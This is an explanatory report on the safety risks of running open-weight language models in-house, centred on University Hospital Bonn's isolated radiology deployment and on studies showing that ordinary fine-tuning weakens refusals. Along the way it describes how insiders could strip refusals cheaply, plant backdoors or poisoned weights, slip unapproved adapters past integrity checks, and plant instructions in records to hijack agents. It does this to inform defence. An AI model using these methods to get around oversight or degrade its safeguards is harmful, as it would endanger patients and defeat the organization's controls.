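# Safety risks when organizations run open-weight AI models in-house

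## Open-weight models inside an organization, and who can change them

A large language model produces text by calculating with its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most developers withhold the training data and training code.

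Hospitals, banks and other firms download open-weight models and run them on servers they control, which is called in-house deployment. This can keep sensitive data on the premises and may cost less. But the organization also takes on safety work that a vendor would otherwise do, and some of its people can now retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or replace it with another model. An insider here means any employee, contractor or supplier with authorized access to the model or the systems around it, whether or not they intend harm.

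### How an in-house model works

Weights are files, and they do nothing until a program called an inference server loads them into memory, accepts requests and returns the model's text. Most staff reach this program through an application, such as a chat window or a panel in the patient-records software, which adds material to the request before passing it on. That material includes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which come before any user's message (for example, "answer only from the hospital's own guidelines"). The application may also look up internal documents and attach them. Filters can screen both the request and the answer, and a log can record them.

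*MITRA* (2026) describes a small system of this type at a physics collaboration. A Mistral model with 7.2 billion weights, compressed to fit on modest graphics cards, runs on the group's own machines through Ollama, a popular inference server. The application searches the collaboration's documents and sends passages to the model without any unpublished results leaving the network.

System prompts, filters and logs sit outside a model's weights. Safety training changes the weights themselves, and through it the developer teaches the model to answer with care and to refuse requests it has learned to treat as harmful. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests and filtered hazardous biological material out of its training data, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Because these refusals depend on the weights, anyone who can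 change the weights can change the refusals.

### Ways to change a model

Editing the system prompt is the easiest change. It takes seconds, needs no knowledge of machine learning and leaves the weights alone.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data, such as discharge letters or loan files. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how Thomson Reuters, the legal-information and news company, retrained all 397 billion weights of a Qwen model for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run cost under $450,000 in computing, but they put the whole programme, including staff and experiments, at about $40 million.

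Few hospitals could spend that, and few need to. A cheaper method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The weights of one layer form a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, where the rank *r* is a small number that the engineer picks:

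W' = W + BA

For a 4096 by 4096 layer and a rank of 16, *W* has 16,777,216 numbers, while *B* and *A* have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 each. Training therefore adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.78 percent as many. *B* starts as all zeros, so *BA* is zero and the model is initially unchanged. However, *BA* can represent only corrections of rank 16 or lower. The method relies on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task seldom requires a higher rank.

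Together, the small matrices for all the layers make up a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model while its original weights stay fixed. An engineer can keep the adapter as a separate file, which the inference server loads or drops as needed, or permanently add *BA* to *W*, since the two have the same shape. A weight integrity check tests whether the weights in use are exactly those the organization approved. If the check covers only the original weights, a model with an unapproved adapter loaded from a separate file will pass it.

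Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its stored weights. *Activation Surgery* (2026) identifies self-hosted servers as one place where someone with access to the running system could do this.

Fine-tuning can also cause safety drift, an unintended change in a model's safety behaviour after someone modifies it, even when the training data is harmless. Poisoned data consists of training examples that someone planted to make the model misbehave. It may create a backdoor, which is hidden misbehaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain phrase or customer's name.

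### Why organizations host models themselves

Of the reasons to run a model in-house, data protection is the one hospitals and banks can compromise on least. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of programming assistants, explains that customers can reach closed models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 only through a vendor's cloud service, while open-weight models can run on internal hardware. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, writes that business leaders ask where their data goes, who can see it and how long the provider keeps it. These questions are reasonable, though Morgan is chief executive of Ollama and profits when businesses choose to run models locally. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) adds that smaller companies want to depend less on a provider. Hosting a model in-house still leaves a privacy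 problem, because prompts containing patient or customer details move into logs that the organization's own administrators can open.

Running a model in-house can look much cheaper than paying a vendor. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) gives the example of a mid-sized hospital that sends its model 15 requests a second for twelve hours a day, or about 648,000 requests a day. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, that traffic would cost $900,000 a year, while a server that can handle it costs $150,000 to buy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) measured costs for the same model that were 2 to 26 times lower on owned hardware than through a cloud service; the cost of one test run fell from $92.07 to $6.85. However, the hospital example compares a year of a vendor's service with only the purchase price of a server, leaving out electricity, the engineers who maintain the server, and staff time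 for monitoring, filtering and testing. The purchase price also stays the same even if the server is idle for half the day.

Customization is the remaining motive and the one most relevant to safety. Thomson Reuters wanted a model that was good at legal research, and Chen and colleagues also trained it towards the institution's values, using written principles they call a constitution. A bank might want answers in the style of its compliance department, and a hospital might want a model that will discuss overdoses frankly with toxicologists. These aims are all legitimate, and each requires giving someone permission to change how the model behaves.

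### How far adoption has gone

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the findings of a joint inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, concluded that the models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They attributed the models' wide use to low cost, easy customization and performance close to the best available.

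IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies the inquiry used as examples. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models. One is for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one of these models, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, though it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only because an independent developer recognized the base model. Outside the inquiry, Fortune (2026) reported in July that Siemens was experimenting with Chinese AI for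 its daily operations.

These cases establish that large firms adapt open-weight models and put them to serious use. They are weaker evidence about in-house deployment. Airbnb's models run on a service provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of the committees' findings. The available totals have similar gaps:

- Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, by the committees' figure, but a download may end up serving ten thousand employees or none.
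- On-premises equipment took 15.9 percent of the world's spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, according to the market-research firm IDC, whose estimate *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* cites. That is a share of spending, and it gives no count of models or users.
- Open-weight models rose from 7 percent of the traffic through one popular gateway, run by the company Vercel, in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026, as Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports. A gateway passes requests to models that other companies host.
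- Morgan states that 85 percent of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama on desktop computers. The number comes from the vendor, and a company may qualify with a handful of curious engineers.

Use of open-weight models is clearly growing fast, but the number that organizations run on their own servers remains uncertain. The committees investigated where the models come from, the data and training behind them, and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). But origin matters much less for the risk from insiders, because an engineer can retrain American weights as easily as Chinese ones.

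### Safety work that passes to the organization

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains what a developer can do for a closed model but not for one whose weights are public, such as monitoring usage. A vendor sees the requests that reach its servers, so it can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. When a bank runs the model itself, no outsider sees the requests, and misuse goes unnoticed unless the bank keeps logs and someone reads them.

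Vendors also run their models with filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. A downloaded model comes without these filters, or with optional ones that anyone who controls the system can switch off. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that in some contexts enterprises will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models.

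A vendor that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once. With open weights, a fix helps only those who install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.AI, which co-developed the framework, releases open-weight models itself, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty of updating them. A hospital that has fine-tuned its copy with an adapter also needs to test the adapter again, because it may behave differently on the new weights.

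A developer cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. An organization that discovers a similar fault in its own copy has to decide to switch it off, and before that it has to know how many copies there are and which applications call them.

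Running a model in-house has the advantage that no vendor can change it overnight while a clinical procedure depends on it, and staff can test the exact weights they will use. But such models tend to lack outside review. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that models which AI companies use only internally escape the outside testing that comes with a public release. Similarly, nobody outside a bank has examined its fine-tuned version of a model, even if researchers around the world have examined the original weights.

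### What each insider can read, change and conceal

A threat model describes who could cause harm and what access they would have. Natanzi and Tang (2026) present one for language-model systems in general in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. They distinguish people who can only send prompts from people who can supply training data or adapters, and they put everyone with privileged access to logs, prompts, model versions or settings in a single class, "insider or operator". In a hospital or bank, that class includes jobs with very different powers. The table below divides it by job and shows what each insider could do where the organization has no special controls.

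| Insider | Can read | Can change | Can conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user (a nurse, a loan officer) | Own conversations; documents that the application retrieves for that account | Own prompts; any shared documents the user may edit, which the model may later draw on | Little: can disguise the purpose of a request or move to an unapproved tool, but cannot erase the log |
| Application administrator | System prompt, filter settings, usually all users' conversations | System prompt, filters, user permissions, the choice of model that the application calls | A brief change to the prompt or filters, if the application keeps no history of versions |
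| Machine-learning engineer | Weights, adapters, training data, test results | Weights and adapters through fine-tuning; the training data; often the safety tests as well | A backdoor or poisoned examples inside a routine update; test results that look bad |
| Server administrator | Everything on the machine, including stored weights, raw logs and prompts in memory | Any file, including the whole model; the inference server; internal signals while the model runs | Traces of the change, if the logs sit on the same machine; steering that leaves stored weights intact |
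| Outside contractor | Whatever the contract account opens, plus data sent out for the work | The models, adapters or software it delivers; live systems, if it does remote maintenance | Anything done before delivery, on computers that the organization cannot inspect |

In practice, these roles are less clearly separated. In a small hospital, one person may train the model, run the server and edit the system prompt, and so hold the powers listed in three rows of the table. An ordinary user who installs Ollama on an office laptop becomes the server administrator of a private copy, and the only filters and logs are those the laptop provides. The damage is limited because that copy can mislead only the people who rely on it.

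The rows also differ in how suspicious a change to the model would look. A server administrator doesn't normally replace the model file, so an alert colleague may ask about it. A machine-learning engineer changes the model as part of the job, so a harmful update can resemble the harmless ones before it. Cutting the servers off from the internet would not stop either person, because both already work inside the network.

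### Mistakes, workarounds and malice

The same altered model can result from very different intentions, and the intention affects which controls have a chance of working.

Someone who makes a mistake neither intends nor foresees the effect on safety. For example, an engineer fine-tunes a model on ordinary clinical letters, and it then answers questions it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues class this as an accident risk and note that safety behaviour may not survive custom fine-tuning. An administrator who deletes a line of the system prompt while tidying it makes the same kind of mistake. Because these people have nothing to hide, they will run whatever test the organization asks for and report a bad result, so a decent test before release can catch many of these mistakes.

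In a well-meant workaround, someone knowingly gets around a refusal or a rule because the work seems to require it. For example, a pharmacist needs a lethal dose for a safety protocol, the model declines to give it, and an engineer who wants to help changes the model so that it stops refusing. There is indirect evidence that staff are willing to act like this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The figure mixes suspicion with proof and concerns the use of prohibited tools, not changes to approved ones, but it is a reason not to assume that a written prohibition will be enough. Someone who makes a well-meant change may skip a test that would block it, or may not mention the change. A quick way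 to request an exception could prevent more trouble than a stricter rule.

Malice covers anyone who intends harm or private gain. Delaney and colleagues break the insider threat down into means, motive and opportunity, and they fear sabotage, misuse and theft of the weights at AI companies. Theft matters less when anyone can download the original weights for free, though a version trained on patient or customer records may have memorized parts of them. The risk of sabotage is almost the same. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) gives the example of an engineer at a model developer who adds poisoned training examples so that the model writes code with more security holes. A bank's engineer with access to the training data could attempt the same. The means can also be inexpensive. Bot Mutiny relays the committees' account that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of the newest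 model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. A malicious insider also has reason to study the organization's tests and choose a change that the tests will miss. To guard against this, the organization needs checks that the insider cannot edit and a second person who must approve each change.

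## University Hospital Bonn's in-house model

University Hospital Bonn offers its more than 10,000 employees a language model that runs on the hospital's own hardware, and it allows them to enter patient records without removing names. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radiology and research-IT departments built the system, which approvals they needed, and how well it worked for 22 radiologists in a one-week pilot in July 2025. The team thought local hosting alone would not keep patient data safe, because a software flaw, a wrong setting or a tampered download could still leak it. They therefore concentrated on stopping data from leaving the server.

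### From the browser to the model

The pilot ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, on one server with eight graphics cards. The cards have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 in total. At one byte per weight, the model would need 671 gigabytes, so the team ran a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely.

Each program on the server runs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and network connections. A doctor's request goes from a browser on the hospital network to Nginx, a proxy that forwards only the traffic its rules allow. Nginx passes the request to Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface that manages accounts and conversations. Open WebUI sends the text to vLLM, the inference server, and the answer returns by the same route. During the pilot, the median wait for the first piece of text was about three seconds. Prometheus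 collects measurements of how the system is running, and Grafana displays them.

The team designed the platform so that the hospital can change models without redesigning the security around them. This is practical because smaller, newer models such as gpt-oss-120b should run considerably faster on the same server. But it also means the security measures work the same way whichever weights vLLM loads, including weights an insider has altered.

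### Network isolation

The containers sit in three network zones. The entry zone holds the Nginx proxy, which accepts traffic only from the hospital's own network. Open WebUI and vLLM are in an internal zone with no gateway, so they have no route to any outside network. An optional exit zone handles the few outward connections the service needs. For example, Open WebUI has to consult the hospital's central directory of user accounts when somebody logs in. That connection passes through a small dedicated proxy, which the team calls an airlock. The proxy can reach only private addresses the team entered in advance.

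A firewall on the server also enforces the same limits. Its rules are outside the containers, so an attacker who takes over the chat interface would have to break out of its container before editing them.

Automated tests check that these barriers work. They try to reach public internet addresses from inside the containers and pass only if the attempts fail. They also compare the firewall's rules and exceptions with the intended ones, and check that the proxy rejects connections from addresses not on its list. The team can rerun the tests after a software update to catch any path the update has reopened.

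A monitor also checks the isolation while the service runs. If a forbidden outward connection becomes possible, the containers shut down automatically. Clinicians then lose the service until someone fixes the fault, but that is better than leaving patient records exposed.

The system passed every test, and the monitor detected no breach during the pilot. However, the team wrote the tests itself, and 22 radiologists doing their normal work did little to test the defences. Nowak and colleagues mention a live security audit but report no trial in which skilled attackers tried to extract data.

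Other organizations also treat isolation as a basic precaution. AuntMinnie's *Report highlights LLM cybersecurity threats*, a news story about a special report in radiology, relays advice that hospitals should start by deploying models in secure, isolated environments. The security firm Synacktiv went further and gave its own model server no outside connection. The server's first version also stores no input data and allows no custom training. Bonn's service keeps chats and depends on the staff directory, so it cannot be as closed as Synacktiv's server.

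### What the approving bodies required

The board of directors funded the system and formally approved running it on clinical infrastructure. The data protection officer asked for an assessment of the architecture, data flows and safeguards, and set a 30-day limit on keeping chats. The information security officer required the live audit and a document on the software, its access controls and its security measures.

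The works council, the elected body that represents employees in German workplaces, required that use of the model remain voluntary and that nobody collect usage statistics to monitor employees. The compliance department concluded that the hospital is a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act, roughly an organization that uses an AI system, as opposed to the provider that develops it. The department also made a course on AI mandatory before anyone gets access. Completing the course adds an employee to a group in the staff directory, and Open WebUI admits only members of that group, which enforces the requirement more firmly than a written policy would.

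The limits on chats and statistics protect patients and staff, but they also make misuse harder to investigate. Under the 30-day limit, an administrator who looks through other people's chats can read at most a month of them, but a doctor who realizes in March that an answer from January was strange can no longer retrieve the chat. A count of requests per user would reveal an employee who suddenly put hundreds of records through the model, but the hospital has agreed not to compile such counts to watch its staff.

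Keeping that agreement requires some attention to software updates. Version 0.8.0 of Open WebUI added a dashboard that ranks users by activity, according to the update notice *chore(deps): update ghcr.io/open-webui/open-webui docker tag to v0.8.0*. An administrator who installed the update for other reasons could end up with the statistics that the works council ruled out. Nowak and colleagues do not report which version Bonn runs.

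None of the conditions they describe deals with changes to the model. The document on access controls may cover who can replace the weights, but they give no details of it.

### The radiologists' pilot

Seventeen of the 22 participants were residents, who are doctors still training in their specialty. The chat interface offered participants ten prompt templates for tasks such as translating a report or drafting its conclusion, and they used these when they thought it worthwhile. Afterwards they filled in a survey that asked about critical errors, which the team defined as invented, missing or incorrect statements that could have harmful clinical consequences if nobody corrected them.

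Three of the 16 radiologists who used the model to draft conclusions reported at least one critical error, as did two of the 18 who used it to correct and improve reports, one of the nine who asked it for diagnosis codes, and one of the five who had it restructure CT reports. Nobody reported a critical error in the other six tasks, which included simplifying reports for patients and applying radiology guidelines.

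Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is more dependable at reworking existing text than at writing new text. That is plausible, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Correcting and restructuring reports both start from existing text, and both produced critical errors. One in five is a slightly higher share than three in 16. Translation got the best quality ratings, but from only two users. No independent panel checked the answers, so the survey also missed any errors the radiologists overlooked.

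Relying on users to report errors may work even less well in a permanent service. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an in-house model at another European university hospital, where use grew from 28 physicians to 1,028 users. Feedback fell after the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring. In Bonn, automated monitoring would have to comply with the agreement with the works council.

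It is unclear how many people in Bonn use the service now. A figure of 10,000 employees may suggest more use than there is. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, a survey at another German university hospital, reports 322 users there.

### The threats the team planned for

Nowak and colleagues list five "selected" threats and the main defences against each.

| Threat | How the attack would work | Main defences |
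|---|---|---|
| Malicious weights | The model file, or the code that loads it, contains a hidden program that tries to send data out | Internal network with no route out; firewall |
| Compromised software | An open-source component or a ready-made container arrives with malware inside | Firewall; monitoring of the isolation |
| Abuse of the login connection | An attacker tries to smuggle data out through the airlock to the staff directory | Dedicated proxy; fixed addresses; certificate checks |
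| Break-in through the chat interface | An attacker uses a flaw in the web application to run commands, then tries to take over the server | Hardened proxy; minimal privileges for containers; firewall |
| Stolen credentials | An attacker finds encryption keys or directory passwords in stored files | Secrets held in memory; read-only files; few places where programs can write |

Break-ins through the chat interface are a realistic concern. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2698*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how any logged-in user of Open WebUI could run code and reach internal services, even where the administrator had turned code execution off. The flaw, fixed in version 0.8.12, involved a separate container for running code. Nowak's team does not list such a container among the system's components, so Bonn may never have been exposed. On affected systems, a firewall like Bonn's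 could have kept the code from sending data to the internet, but not necessarily from reaching other containers on the internal network.

The first threat in the table is a model file that runs hidden code. But poisoned weights can do harm without running code, by making the model give bad answers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* describes an adversary who poisons a model's weights and passes them off as the originals. Blocking outbound traffic would not stop bad answers, because they only go from the server to a doctor's screen.

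None of the five threats is an authorized employee changing the model. The team published only a selection, so the hospital may have defences against this that are not in the table.

### How far isolation restrains insiders

The published design can be tested against the background section's table of insiders. For an ordinary user, isolation prevents the model and the programs around it from sending a patient's record to an outside server. It does not cover the user's own computer, where anyone can copy text from the browser and email it. Users may also be able to change the model's instructions in their own chats. *Configuring Open WebUI for AI Interaction*, by the software company SUSE, lists setting the system prompt of one's own chat among ordinary users' permissions. Bonn may have turned this off, and the change affects only that user's chat.

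An ordinary user could do more damage if the hospital adds agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The team hopes to test these on the same platform. They argue that an agent working only with internal clinical databases handles trusted data, which lowers the risk that an outsider hijacks it with planted instructions. This is true of outsiders, but many employees can write in a patient's record, and one of them could plant instructions there.

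The application administrator has much more power. According to *Roles*, a page of Open WebUI's documentation, administrators have full control of the system and bypass most permission checks by default, although some settings can restrict them. One of the pilot's templates asks the model to recommend follow-up for lung nodules and includes a summary of the relevant guidelines. Under these, a low-risk patient with a single solid nodule smaller than 6 millimetres needs no routine follow-up, while a nodule of 6 to 8 millimetres requires another scan within 6 to 12 months. If an administrator changed the first threshold from 6 to 8, the model could wrongly recommend no further scan for a patient with a 7-millimetre nodule. An experienced radiologist would probably notice the error, but a tired resident might not. Network tests would not detect the change because it would send nothing out of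 the hospital.

A machine-learning engineer could produce similar errors by retraining the model. The hospital probably has people who could do this, since an earlier study that Nowak led also looked into developing open models (University of Bonn, 2025). Isolation would stop hidden code in the engineer's model file from contacting an outside server, but none of the automated tests that Nowak and colleagues list checks the model's answers or whether its weights are the approved ones.

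The server administrator can undo the isolation, because the firewall runs on the machine they control. The team also describes its firewall rules as applying to traffic that the server forwards from the containers, so these rules alone would not block commands that an administrator runs directly on the server. The hospital's wider network may have a firewall that would block them, and it would be a stronger barrier if a different team ran it. The tests and the automatic shutdown are more useful against mistakes. If an administrator accidentally opens a path to the internet during maintenance, the containers should stop before much data can escape.

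The design probably restrains outside contractors better than any other insiders. Software they deliver cannot easily send patient data back to them, and they can use the service remotely only through the hospital's own network. But a contractor could deliver a fine-tuned model with a backdoor, which would need no outside connection. The trigger could be a phrase in an ordinary referral letter that a doctor pastes into the chat.

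## Ordinary fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training

The automated tests at University Hospital Bonn would not detect safety drift, such as a model refusing fewer harmful requests after an engineer retrains it on ordinary radiology reports. The engineer would see that the model had improved at its task and would have no particular reason to look for other changes.

### The original finding and larger tests

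Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful responses, on average, after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly. These are two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this work and cites another team that found the same problem in a Llama-2 model after training it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

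A much larger test followed in November 2026. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on harmless datasets. They repeated each run with several random seeds, which set chance details such as the order of the examples, and produced 138 fine-tuned versions. They then sent each version 288 harmful requests. The team counted refusals as weakened if a version's compliance rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's, which was true of 84 of the 138 versions.

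The type of data made a large difference. Across seven of the models, LoRA adapters trained on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions, with a median rise of 22 points. Dolly did so in 18 of 21 versions and a set of programming instructions in 15. GSM8K weakened refusals in only one of the seven models, and MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, in none. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally declined to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began listing steps, but after training on the same number of GSM8K examples, it still declined.

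This does not show that medical data is safe for a hospital to use in fine-tuning. MedQA consists of exam questions, whereas an assistant for staff needs examples of open-ended requests with full replies, which are more like the examples in Alpaca. None of the datasets contained clinical notes or bank correspondence.

How much fine-tuning weakens safety also depends on the training method and the amount of data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples. Updating all the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. With a LoRA adapter the share was 2.4 percent, but it reached 44.8 percent when the adapter was trained on 5,000 examples. A bank that finds no loss of safety after training an adapter on a small dataset therefore has to test again when it trains on a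 larger one.

### Why refusals weaken

A model generates each word or part of a word based on the text before it, so a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Safety training may therefore mainly affect a reply's first words, and fine-tuning on examples that go straight to the answer could undo that training while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. Guo and colleagues tested this by making fine-tuned models start their replies with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Without changing any weights, this cut harmful replies from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in a Llama model that had received a lot of extra safety training, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in a version with less safety training.

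Forgetting is another possible cause. If the model had forgotten which requests are harmful, its internal signals would no longer distinguish them from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues checked this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals and give each request a score. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the scores were:

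d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores

The share of the separation that survives fine-tuning is d′ after fine-tuning divided by d′ before it. At the end of the user's request, at least 97 percent survived in every version, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. At the last point before the reply, where the model picks its first word, a median of 38 percent survived in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in the others.

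This is evidence against forgetting, although the probes kept somewhat less of their separation (a median of 84 percent in the weakened versions) on requests from sources new to them. Probes also can't show that the model uses the information they detect, so the shrinkage may accompany the weaker refusals without causing them.

The speed of recovery is further evidence against forgetting. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring harmful replies back to zero after the 100-example training. Forgetting probably plays a larger part in heavier training. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 28.0 percent after all its weights were trained on 5,000 examples, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

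Fine-tuning might also overwrite the weights that refusals depend on. Each training example shifts the weights in some direction, and refusals weaken if that direction conflicts with the earlier safety training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and it gave harmful replies to 52.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 percent after training on 100 random examples. Conflict evidently makes the damage worse, but even the low-conflict examples left the model answering more than half of the harmful requests.

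Guo and colleagues conclude that the damage is mainly in the model's last layers. When they copied the original model's final-layer signals into the fine-tuned model, they restored 96.9 percent of its lost preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because those signals largely determine the next word, so copying them would restore the refusal wherever the damage began. In five of the eight models that Cao and colleagues studied, the change was already visible halfway through the layers.

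The answers in the training data seem to matter more than the training itself. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, which damaged its safety training far less than the original answers did. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it at first refuses can make it comply with harmful ones too, while ordinary Alpaca data barely changed its harmfulness. A toxicology or fraud department may well have many harmless requests that a model would refuse, so a model trained on its work needs especially careful testing.

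### When harmfulness rises and then falls

The National Research Council Canada, where Fraser and colleagues work, published a larger study in June 2026 that complicates their earlier result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its task, as practitioners do. Otherwise the settings are arbitrary and the safety results are hard to compare.

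They trained two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights each. The five datasets were Alpaca, GSM8K, two sets of science questions called ARC and Science10k, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short texts. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, with a rank of 16 or 64 and adapters on a few or all of the suitable layers. Each of the 80 runs lasted five epochs, or passes through the training data, and they tested the model after every epoch. The safety test had 1,840 questions from four collections, and they used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content, to judge the replies.

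Harmfulness generally rose in the first and second epochs and fell later. By the end of training, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, and the 4-billion-weight Qwen model was often safer. Only the smallest Llama model was more harmful on average. Accuracy on the task was usually highest after the last epoch, so the version an organization would most likely deploy often came after harmfulness had peaked. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers.

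The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard judged harmful, before training and in the most accurate version for each task. Alpaca is missing because it has no standard measure of accuracy.

| Training data | Llama, 1 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | Qwen, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
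| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Harmfulness rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons, but by more than three points in only three. Two of those three involved the Qwen models trained on ARC, where the judge, Llama Guard, was probably wrong. ARC trains a model to reply with a single letter. The Qwen models did the same on the safety questions, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. A hospital that trains a model to return only diagnosis codes could get the same false alarm.

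To catch this problem, the team measured perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly, as it does with incoherent text. They recommend reporting perplexity beside every safety score. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the task, since a model that replies only with answer letters such as A or B could still choose a harmful option.

The choice of questions and judge also affected the results. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. Models trained on Alpaca had more failures under a second judge than under Llama Guard. The second judge counted every reply that gave substantial help with an unsafe request as a failure.

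In the 2025 study by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness rose in every case and did not fall again with further training. They trained two small models on Alpaca and Dolly, the kind of data that also did the most damage in the tests by Cao and colleagues, and used the stricter of the two judges. The later study mostly used narrower tasks. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, and the claim that fine-tuning always harms safety is therefore too strong. But an organization still can't tell in advance how its own data will affect its model.

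### Models trained for medicine, law and finance

Specialized medical models give similarly mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 of them with their general-purpose counterparts. The researchers had each model control a simulated care robot and gave it 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient someone else's medicine. A judge model classified each response by whether it broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

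Seven of the 14 medical models broke the principles less often than their general-purpose counterparts, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. Google's MedGemma was worse than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and better at 27 billion. The 14 models differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't show which choices helped. The test also involved planning a robot's actions, which is quite different from answering a doctor's question in a chat window.

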